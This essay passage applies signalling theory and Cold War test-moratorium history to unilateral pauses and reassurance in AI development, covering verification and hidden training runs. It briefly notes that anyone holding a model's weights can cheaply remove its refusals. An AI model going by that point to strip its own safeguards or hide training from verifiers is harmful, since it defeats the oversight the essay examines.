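Holsti studied how Dulles described Soviet hostility, strength and success in his public statements, and whether he judged the Soviet Union good or bad overall. When Dulles thought Moscow was behaving less aggressively, he also tended to describe it as weaker or less successful, but his opinion of its character hardly changed. In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, and Dulles told reporters that he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

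Political psychologists call this the inherent bad faith model. Someone who holds it presumes that the opponent is implacably hostile and dismisses friendly acts as propaganda or signs of weakness. Israel's early view of the Palestine Liberation Organization is another standard example. No Soviet behaviour could have counted against Dulles's suspicion, though it was not absurd, since a hostile government under economic strain might well cut its army. His suspicion also encouraged the bad response of applying more pressure to win another concession, on the assumption that weakness had produced the first.

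Dulles may have been less rigid in private. A Secretary of State speaks in public partly to keep allies and Congress firm, so his speeches are an imperfect guide to what he believed.

Jervis, in his work on misperception, thought it normal and often sensible to fit new information to old beliefs, because most evidence is ambiguous and scientists do the same. But he also suggested that people hold on to a mistaken image more easily when the evidence against it arrives bit by bit, since they can explain away each piece. Osgood's small steps limit the initiator's risk, but they also give a suspicious rival evidence in this easily dismissed form. Jervis added that governments with nothing to hide tend to assume others can see their good intentions, so they overrate how clear their gestures are. And a government that gets what it wanted from a rival tends to credit its own pressure, much as Dulles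 did.

Experiments on the American public found a similar bias. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs in response to costly signals, and the signals pushed people's beliefs further apart.

Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern if people disagree about what an aggressive rival would do. Suppose a hawk thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is peaceful, and a dove thinks there is a 60% chance. Both think a peaceful rival would make the gesture 90% of the time. The hawk thinks an aggressive one would do so 85% of the time, and the dove thinks 30%. After the gesture, the hawk's estimate that the rival is peaceful rises to 10.5% and the dove's rises to 82%. Both have applied the rule correctly,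 but the gesture has mainly reassured the dove, who was less worried to begin with.

The choice of Iran also creates a difficulty for the sceptics, because the agreement with Iran included international inspections. Inspections can show that a rival is keeping a promise, but they don't fully prevent biased interpretation, because a hawk can still suspect the rival's reasons for keeping it.

Officials have intelligence reports that might help them judge better than the public, but their advisers may not help. Kertzer and his co-authors also ran a large experiment on groups, which initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and then changed their estimates less when new information came in. Resolve is willingness to stand firm rather than hostility, but the finding suggests that first impressions matter a great deal in a small committee.

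Washington and Beijing already have poor impressions of each other. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge each other's intentions, cites Chinese officials who regarded American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". Officials who think this way would probably ask what the United States hoped to gain by offering to slow AI development.

### A pause by one AI company

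Anthropic applied the sceptical argument to its own industry in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on June 4, 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Favaro and Clark thought it would probably be good to slow AI development if anyone could do so effectively, but they held that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. The others would carry on, and if the least cautious of them caught up, everyone might be less safe.

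They concluded that a meaningful pause needs several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Someone also has to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. This conditional offer was the opposite of Osgood's advice to act first and invite a reply.

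The argument also suited Anthropic commercially. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that the company had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors would not have welcomed a long pause. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it is not enough to reject it.

The argument assumes that competitors would not respond, which is its main weakness. If they matched the pause, the order of the companies would stay the same, and whether rivals match restraint is the point in dispute. The argument may also understate what a leader can do alone. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped, and during that year nobody advances the frontier. The leading American companies are much closer together, so a pause by one of them would hold back the frontier for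 far less time. Anthropic did delay a training run on its own five months later, but for about six weeks, which is a much smaller risk than an open-ended halt.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed another kind of unilateral restraint, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research but would let everyone else use it. Howard reasoned that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage. He did not want a slowdown himself and meant the idea as a challenge to a company that said it wanted one. However, the frontier could still advance if other companies used the model to overtake its maker, so each new leader would have to make the same promise. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was keeping the promise, since they cannot see how it uses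 its own model internally.

The argument was also available to Chinese readers in a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which pointed out the strict limits on Anthropic's proposal and the low expectations it set for a pause by a single laboratory. A Chinese developer who had read the summary would have had little reason to attach much importance to a later pause by one American company.

### How little outsiders can see of AI progress

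Anthropic judged training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. This is partly because a company uses the same chips to train new models, study safety and serve customers. A satellite can photograph a data centre and may show roughly how much power it uses, but a company that paused training could use the spare chips to serve customers and draw as much power as before.

Even a full count of a rival's chips would leave much unknown about its progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) made this case against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expected states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance in AI. Such threats work only if each state can tell how far the other has progressed. The commentary argued that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides because better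 algorithms, model designs and use of data can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a strong model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts, even though DeepSeek released it openly and was not hiding it.

Observers can also suspect a rival of cheating when it has kept its promise. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Progress is also hard to track because it may come in sudden jumps, faster than an intelligence service can report it, and is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying to check on a competitor is hard to distinguish from spying to steal from it. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to understate its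 progress, so its declaration of restraint might be meant to hide that progress.

Miles Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, was more hopeful. He agreed that it is hard to prove a general-purpose technology harmless, and that the proof might expose trade secrets or weaken security. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though cars are a much narrower product. But AI development needs inputs that others can track and people who can reveal what they know. Brundage suggested paying whistleblowers who report a secret data centre or a company that shows its auditors the wrong model. If such a scheme worked, it would raise the chance of discovery, though not everyone who knew about a hidden training run would risk their career to report it.

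### Whether anyone can start without inspectors

Defenders of gestures reply that an observer can discount a promise without disbelieving it. If a gesture is one and a half times as likely to come from a peaceful rival as from a hostile one, it raises an observer's confidence that the rival is peaceful from 30% to 39%. A second gesture of the same strength raises it to 49%, a third to 59% and a fifth to 76%. Osgood hoped a long series of gestures would have roughly this effect.

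A series of gestures is more persuasive than a single gesture only if each one adds new evidence. A rival that has decided to lull its opponent will make the second and third gestures as part of the same plan, so they add little to the first. The series persuades only if a deceiver would be increasingly reluctant to take the later steps.

The reply to this view is stronger on how much trust a rival needs before it reciprocates. If reciprocating a gesture gains 1 when the other side is honest and loses 4 when it is not, it pays off on average only when the probability of honesty is above 80%. To raise that probability from 30% to 80%, the gesture would have to be more than nine times as likely to come from an honest rival as from a dishonest one. If the possible loss is only 0.5, the threshold falls to about 33%, and even a weak gesture is enough. Sceptics may be right that a promise cannot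 justify halting a weapons programme, but it can still justify a small step in return.

Demanding verification first can also keep cooperation from starting. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. A government that distrusts its rival will not admit the rival's inspectors, but it has little reason to trust the rival without inspections. Brundage proposes that the two sides disclose information a little at a time, each waiting for the other to respond. He also points to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Anthropic conceded that earlier verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long, which weakens its case for waiting until such a system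 exists.

Small unverified steps are therefore worth answering with small steps, and they may be the only way to make inspection possible. The reply does not show that they often lead to inspection. The voluntary notices agreed at Helsinki preceded the inspections agreed at Stockholm eleven years later, but Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the year before Moscow accepted inspections. His arrival may explain that decision better than the decade of patchy compliance before it.

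## The view that cost can stand in for verification

Even a sceptic should take some reassurance from a gesture that an aggressive rival would seldom make. The political scientists James Fearon and Andrew Kydd built theories on the idea that a gesture can meet this test if it requires a large enough sacrifice. Fearon worked mainly on how states make threats and commitments believable, and Kydd on how they reassure each other. If an aggressive government would lose more from restraint than it could gain by looking peaceful, only a security-seeking government will show restraint. A rival can then learn something about that government's intentions without inspecting anything.

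In the earlier example, a gesture that security-seekers make 90% of the time and aggressors 30% raised the observer's estimate that the rival is security-seeking from 30% to 56%. A second gesture of the same quality triples the odds again and raises the estimate to 79%. Suppose that, compared with ignoring the gestures, the observer gains 4 from mutual restraint and loses 6 if the rival exploits it. If p is the chance that the rival is security-seeking, the observer does better on average by answering when 4p > 6(1 − p), or p > 60%. The estimate passes that threshold only after the second gesture.

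The second gesture adds nothing, however, if 90% of the aggressors that made the first would also make the second. Extending a halt to missile tests by six months probably adds little, because a government that could accept the halt can usually accept the extension. Withdrawing troops from a border may add more, because it would hinder a different plan.

### When only an honest sender will pay

This view comes from economics. In Michael Spence's 1973 account of hiring, employers can't observe an applicant's ability directly, so they use degrees to judge it. Degrees are harder for less able people to get, so a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

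For a gesture, let B be what a government gains if its rival believes it and c what the gesture costs it. S stands for a security-seeking government and A for an aggressive one, and making no gesture is worth zero. The gesture separates the two completely when

B_S − c_S ≥ 0 > B_A − c_A

In words, making the sacrifice leaves a security-seeker better off, or at least no worse off, and leaves an aggressor worse off. A single gesture that met this condition would prove that the state making it is a security-seeker. The 90% and 30% in the example describe a more ordinary case, in which the sacrifice deters most aggressors but not all.

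If both types lost the same amount by making the gesture, the condition could hold only if the security-seeker gained more from being believed. With threats, the honest sender often gains more, since a government that really would fight over a province presumably cares more about keeping it. With reassurance, the aggressor usually gains more, because it gets a calmer rival and the chance to exploit that rival. The aggressor must therefore lose more by making the gesture, by enough to outweigh its extra gain. Scrapping tanks can meet this requirement, because a state that planned to invade has to give up the invasion, while a state with no such plan gives up only some insurance.

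A sender's sacrifice can replace inspections of its later behaviour, but the rival still needs some way to see that the sender has made the sacrifice.

### Kydd's reassurance game

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His game has two rounds. In each, both governments choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, so each takes its first step without knowing whether the other will do the same. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used these payoffs:

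| Own move, rival's move | Security-seeking type | Aggressive type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate against a defector | −1 | −1 |

The security-seeker has the preferences of Jervis's Stag Hunt, and the aggressor has those of his Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government knows its own type but not its rival's. Its trust, t, is the probability it assigns to its rival being a security-seeker. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight α (alpha), so an α of 0.5 makes the first round half as important as the second.

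Suppose that security-seekers cooperate in the first round, aggressors defect, and both sides cooperate in the second round only if both did so in the first. An aggressor could fake restraint by cooperating in the first round, which lowers its payoff in that round by α whatever its rival does. With probability t, the rival is a security-seeker that will cooperate again in the second round, and the aggressor can then gain 2 by defecting. The aggressor therefore has no incentive to fake restraint if α ≥ 2t.

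A security-seeker that cooperates first gains α if the rival cooperates too and loses α if it does not. When trust is below one-half, this is an average loss of α(1 − 2t). But it also has a chance t of finding a partner and earning 2 in the second round, so the risk is worth taking if α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. Together the two conditions give

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

With trust at 30%, the opening step must matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the later one. Below that range aggressors will fake it, and above it security-seekers won't risk it. The upper limit is above the lower one for any trust between zero and one-half, so a suitable first step exists at each of those levels. Kydd wrote in 2005 that security-seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

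But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. At 10% trust, the step must matter between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much as what follows, and no government can measure the importance of a troop withdrawal that precisely. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, call this a Goldilocks problem. They expect real gestures either to carry so little risk that an aggressor would copy them or to be so dangerous that nobody honest would try them. Kydd showed that gestures between these extremes are possible in principle, but they may often be unavailable in practice.

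Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random, gave each a type, and told them the chance that their partner was security-seeking: one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first round they saw what their partner had done and could earn 50 cents by guessing the partner's type correctly.

As Kydd expected, cooperation was a more reliable sign of a security-seeker when the first round mattered more. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round mattered least and nearly 85% when it mattered most. Players also put more trust in a cooperative partner when the first round mattered most. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round was moderately important.

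But security-seekers cooperated much less than they should have. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of them should have cooperated in the second round. Even at the best level of stakes, only a little over 40% of these pairs did, and the highest figure with high initial trust was 54%. With low trust, 60 to 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Many players were too pessimistic. In conditions where opening with cooperation was the better choice, security-seekers still defected 43% of the time. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

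Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than students, but these students, like Lindskold's, could immediately see what their partner had done.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, chiefly through audience costs. These are the punishment a leader faces at home for backing out of a public commitment. Or they can sink costs by spending something now, as when a government mobilises troops.

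Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two kinds differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. Quek's examples are mostly threats, but each kind can also apply to restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example of restraint |
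|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president promises voters never to strike first with AI weapons |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does afterwards | An AI company leaves its chips idle for six weeks |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A government commits itself to years of payments for equipment that records how its data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | A government converts a tank factory to make tractors, which pays only if it stays at peace |

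Most real gestures mix these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. An AI company that announces a pause loses time it cannot recover and risks some embarrassment if someone catches it training in secret. A government can often stop paying installment costs, however, and Quek notes that it may therefore also need to tie its hands to make the future payments believable.

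*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public promises to test models and votes in international bodies. It lists licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, ongoing verification and chip tracking as installment costs, and research that makes models easier to interpret as reducible costs.

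Many of these steps are expensive, but few would burden an aggressive developer more than a peaceful one. A company racing to build the most powerful model also wants good testing facilities, because customers don't buy models that fail. A rival that sees it spend a billion dollars on testing learns that the company is rich and careful, but such a company may still want to win. Promises to limit what a model may do, or to let others track the developer's chips, are more informative because they would hinder a company that planned to pull ahead of its rivals.

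CSET also warned that signals can have costs their senders never intended. When the American government promotes "democratic AI", built around civil liberties and privacy, it risks offending partners that don't share those values and invites charges of hypocrisy. Companies may also judge costs differently from governments, so an official in Beijing could badly misjudge how costly a delay is for a firm in San Francisco.

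### Whether receivers notice the price

A costly gesture can reassure a rival only if the rival takes the cost into account. In an earlier set of experiments, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek gave some players strong reasons to stand firm in a dispute and others weak ones, and let them spend money to show their resolve. Players with strong reasons spent more often, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to back down after seeing them spend. Quek called this a sender-receiver gap. A government in the sender's position would make a real sacrifice and then wonder why its rival was unmoved, or even conclude that the rival is hostile.

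Politicians may be better at reading costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the politicians thought a state was, and the Israeli public responded to them too.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek varied both the kind and the size of the cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory. Each person read that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

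A small sunk cost did not raise the average rating, which was 3.42 for a free threat, 2.99 for a cheap one and 4.27 for an expensive one. The drop from free to cheap was small enough to be chance. Tied hands produced the same pattern. Installment costs had the weakest effect, with no clear difference between a free threat and an expensive one, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs raised the rating at every step, from 3.11 for a free threat to 4.04 for a cheap one and 4.95 for an expensive one. Readers apparently found it natural that a country would act to get its money back.

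If the same holds for restraint, a half-hearted gesture may be no more convincing than a speech. That would count against Osgood's proposal to begin with small steps, though he relied on a long series of them and Quek tested single signals. It also suggests that governments should give more thought to deposits, which they would get back by behaving well, than to sacrifices they cannot recover.

However, these experiments concern threats, and a sacrifice that proves toughness does not necessarily prove good will. There is less research on assurances. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that the consequences of breaking a promise can make an assurance credible. It also cites work by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), which found that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable. But in survey experiments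 on the Iran agreement by Kertzer and his colleagues, the people who most needed reassurance responded least.

### When the prize is dominance

Patell and Guest, of the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apply the theory to a very hard case, in which the United States seems about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before anyone else. Rivals might fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI could give a country that advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, but a frightened government might attack first to prevent it.

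Patell and Guest ask how Washington could convince such a government that the United States would not use its advantage to destroy other countries' sovereignty, which they call "trampling". Unlike in a training pause, the United States would keep developing AI and promise only to limit how it used the result.

Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a gesture made now shows how the United States behaves while other countries can still resist it, but the promise concerns a time when they might be unable to. The second is that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

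The second problem, type shift, is that intentions change. Signalling models usually treat a state as permanently peaceful or aggressive, but governments lose elections and power can change the people who hold it. Let V be what the rival loses if the United States tramples it, and c what it loses by starting a war to prevent that. Even if the rival is certain that today's American leaders are peaceful, it will hold back only if the chance of their turning aggressive is no more than c/V. If it would lose 10 by starting a war and 100 by being trampled, it will attack when that chance is above 10%. A rival that follows American elections might well estimate the chance to be higher than that.

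Sunk costs fail here because they cannot meet the separating condition. Suppose war would also cost the United States 10, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing extra to a peaceful one. A peaceful government would pay up to 10 for a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and then gain dominance. The aggressive government would therefore accept any price the peaceful one would, and more readily. Installment costs fail in the same way, since the sender pays them whether or not it later tries to dominate its rival.

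Kydd's game leads to the same difficulty. With trust at 30%, an aggressor will fake the opening step unless that step matters at least 60% as much as what comes later. When what comes later is control of the world, almost nothing a government can do today matters that much.

The argument is weaker for ordinary rivalries, where the later gain is modest and an aggressor gives up something substantial by holding back now. It applies to AI companies only to the extent that they think the race has a winner. A developer that expected to overtake its competitors permanently would gladly lose six weeks if that persuaded them to slow down. If it expected them to catch up again by the summer, losing six weeks would be a more serious sacrifice and better evidence of good faith.

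### Deposits and foreclosure

Contingent costs are more promising because they can make even an aggressive government keep its promise. It would do so if the United States would lose more from breaking the promise than the 100 that dominance is worth. Both types of government would make the same promise, so the rival would learn nothing about American intentions, but it could still stop worrying about how the United States would act.

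A penalty that large is hard to find. Audience costs are probably too small, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that had become more powerful than they were.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest a reducible cost in the form of escrow, where a third party holds property until someone has kept a promise. The United States would hand over something valuable and lose it if it trampled anyone. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack, so Patell and Guest look for an asset that it could leave in other hands indefinitely and still use. Their best candidate is AI chips. The United States would house many of them in a country over which it had little control and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its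 promise.

It is hard to set the right size for the deposit. A small one would not deter an aggressor, and no Congress would approve one big enough to outweigh the gains from dominance. Since AI might make almost anything more abundant, Patell and Guest consider depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more of. An overwhelmingly strong United States might also take the deposit back by force. The host could partly guard against this by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, which would force the United States to strike two targets at once.

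Patell and Guest's "foreclosure guarantees" go further and aim to make trampling impossible. American developers might build AI that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to help with conquest even if the president asked. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. A model that refused to design a weapon might still do general research that someone else used to make one, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the restriction on to the next, but they warn that a technique for making an AI's behaviour permanent could just as easily make bad principles permanent.

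They take a related idea, the "active shield", from Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. It would have to recognise an attack, and the owner would have reason to trick it into unlocking, while the enemy would have reason to trick it into staying locked. A simpler version would not work inside another country's borders, so it would only have to detect its own location.

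These proposals still need verification. To trust a foreclosure guarantee, a rival would have to know that the AI systems it had heard of could not or would not help to trample it, and that no others existed. The first is hard to establish because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply remove its refusals. The second might require tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States to rule out secret data centres. Active shields would need similar checks to show that nobody had removed the constraints or built ordinary weapons alongside the shields. Escrow would need less verification, since the host could count the chips in its own buildings, but the rival would still want to know how many the United States kept at home.

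Sunk costs are the easiest costs for a rival to confirm on its own, but they are the weakest evidence when the winner would gain dominance. Guarantees strong enough to matter would need more inspection than any current arms control treaty provides. So in the case Patell and Guest describe, cost does not really replace verification, although it may reduce how much the two sides need.

They also list steps that the United States could begin now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents developers use to describe how a model should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons derived from AI, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They think no single step would be enough, but several together might be. Some could also backfire. For example,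 a new rule on AI weapons might lead a rival to think that such weapons were close.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

All this assumes a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and nearly sure it will abuse it. Patell and Guest think a real government would doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to abuse it. A rival might also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only need to last until the rival caught up.

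Suppose again that the rival will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of being trampled, and that it gives the United States only a 30% chance of being peaceful. If it is certain that the advantage is coming, it sees a 70% chance of being trampled. Two gestures of the quality described at the start of this section would lower that chance to 21%, and a third would bring it below 10%.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50% chance that, if so, the United States will get it first. The danger before any gesture is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%. A single gesture lowers it to just under 9%, and the rival has no reason to attack. These numbers are invented, and the power shift problem makes gestures of that quality hard to find, but the example shows why modest steps that could never prove good intentions might still prevent a war.

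Doubt is much less useful to a government that wants its rival to slow down. A rival that is no longer frightened enough to attack may still build AI as fast as it can to insure against the remaining risk. The doubts may also shrink as American AI improves. A gesture that reassures a rival while the technology is still uncertain could fail a few years later, when the rival has more to fear and the United States has more to gain by breaking its word.

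## Do rivals match restraint they can observe for themselves?

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that drifts across borders, where other countries' aircraft can collect it. In the 1950s, each superpower could therefore tell without inspectors whether the other was still testing bombs above ground. This makes test halts a fair way to judge whether rivals respond to unilateral gestures, since a government that ignored a halt could hardly claim it didn't know about it.

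### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting nuclear tests, which put the United States under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The Soviet Union gave up little by halting then, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. The United States went ahead with its tests through the summer.

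Meanwhile, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to US testing in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The halt would begin with the start of talks if the other nuclear powers would negotiate a ban with inspections, and it would last the year unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

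The talks were due to open on October 31. All three nuclear powers, including Britain, rushed to test before then, and the Soviet halt ended after about six months. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the deadline. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower announced that these explosions released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for the time being" anyway. The last Soviet test had taken place four days before he spoke, so his patience didn't cause the Soviet Union to stop. But it kept a few late explosions from ending the moratorium, much as Osgood would have advised.

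Time reported in 1959 that the testing halt seriously hindered American weapons laboratories' research on compact weapons with less fallout, and that Eisenhower had overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to extend it by two months. He let the pledge lapse at the end of that year. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), he declared the country free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. Laboratory work on weapons continued, but neither superpower tested for another 20 months.

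On August 30, 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. American intelligence had learned of the announcement in advance, but the Office of the Historian's *58. Editorial Note* suggests that the warning did little more than give officials a head start on drafting a reply, which the White House issued two hours after the Soviet broadcast. President Kennedy's televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), described more than 40 tests in two months, including one of 58 megatons, after many months of secret preparation. Because the preparation was secret, other countries could see the breach as soon as it happened but could not foresee it.

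Within days, American intelligence agencies tried to explain the decision in the Office of the Historian's *50. Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought Soviet military leaders had been pressing for tests with growing urgency, above all to develop missile defences. The Soviet leadership had probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. When the United States still hadn't done so by July or August, and the West stood firm in the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leadership decided to go ahead. France had also begun testing in 1960, so a Western ally was gaining knowledge while the Soviet Union held back.

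The Americans were also tempted to resume testing. In *47. Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser*, McNamara recommended preparing to do so because he saw no sign that Moscow would accept a treaty on terms acceptable to Washington. By the summer of 1961, both governments were finding the moratorium harder to keep, and the Soviet Union broke it.

Breaking it did some damage to Moscow's reputation. Time described protests by Danish workers and a sit-down by Bertrand Russell's followers near the Soviet embassy in London. These were audience costs of a sort, though imposed by foreign audiences, and the Soviet government accepted them. The intelligence agencies even suspected that it wanted some of the alarm, because frightened neutral countries might press the West for concessions.

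Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests. He argued that a free country can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen, while a secretive state can order its scientists to stay ready. The secretive state may therefore be better prepared when the restraint ends, even if both sides held back equally. The same reasoning applies well beyond nuclear weapons.

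The moratorium does not look like a trick planned from the start. The Soviet Union went 34 months without testing, a long time to give up research just to lull an opponent, and American agencies treated secret Soviet tests during the halt as only a possibility. The breach was not ruinous either. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April, and Kennedy told television viewers that the Soviet series had not by itself given Moscow superiority. Because the breach was easy to see, the United States could wait for it and then respond, which Jervis thought would make cooperation less dangerous.

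The moratorium had a more disappointing effect on the arms competition. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers in the six years from 1953 to 1958. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium seems to have only postponed much of the testing it stopped.

### Kennedy's speech of June 1963

Fifteen months after his vow, Kennedy offered another uninspected moratorium, though a narrower one. He declared at American University on June 10, 1963, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and promised, "We will not be the first to resume" (Office of the Historian, *328. Editorial Note*). He had come closer to a general halt in January, when he postponed underground tests during talks with Moscow, but he ruled out any indefinite moratorium in his *Statement by the President on Postponing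 Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963). The talks produced no agreement, and the tests resumed within weeks.

The June pledge was designed to give a rival little to exploit. It covered only the tests that were easiest to detect, and it would end as soon as anyone else carried one out. The United States also gave up little by making it. The country had finished a large atmospheric series the previous November, and Etzioni, in his essay on what he called "the Kennedy experiment", reported an expert view that the laboratories would need about a year to analyze the results. The main drawback was political. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls that one Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue".

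The Soviet Union responded quickly. Murrow told Kennedy in *129. Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* that the government newspaper Izvestia had printed the speech in full. On June 15 Khrushchev said he had stopped production of strategic bombers. Etzioni noted that the bombers were probably being phased out anyway and that Moscow offered no proof. Five days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on August 5 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

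Matthew Bunn of Harvard has argued that the strategy worked. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), he noted that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. The Soviets reciprocated, he wrote, by halting tests and then cutting production of nuclear material for weapons, defence budgets and the number of troops at the front in Central Europe.

The test halt is the weakest item on that list. The last Soviet atmospheric test took place in December 1962, almost six months before Kennedy spoke. Both sides had finished their test series, so Moscow could match the American pledge by continuing not to test in the atmosphere. To exploit the pledge, it would have needed a new series ready.

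Khrushchev was also interested in a ban before the speech. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter he sent shortly before Christmas 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which he proposed ending nuclear tests "once and for all". Kennedy's speech announced that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so it cannot have been the reason for agreeing to hold them. Khrushchev's compliment that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt dates from July 26, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, when he had good reason to be gracious.

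China gave both governments a further motive to draw closer. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop short of building a bomb. Khrushchev was quarrelling with the Chinese, and Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, believed he wanted to isolate them as the one nation refusing to cooperate.

Still, Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban out of hand until late spring 1963, and by the end of July he had accepted one. Burr and Montford credit the change to secret messages among Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and then to Kennedy's speech. The speech seems to have hastened an agreement both sides had come to want, though we can't be sure without Soviet records of the decision.

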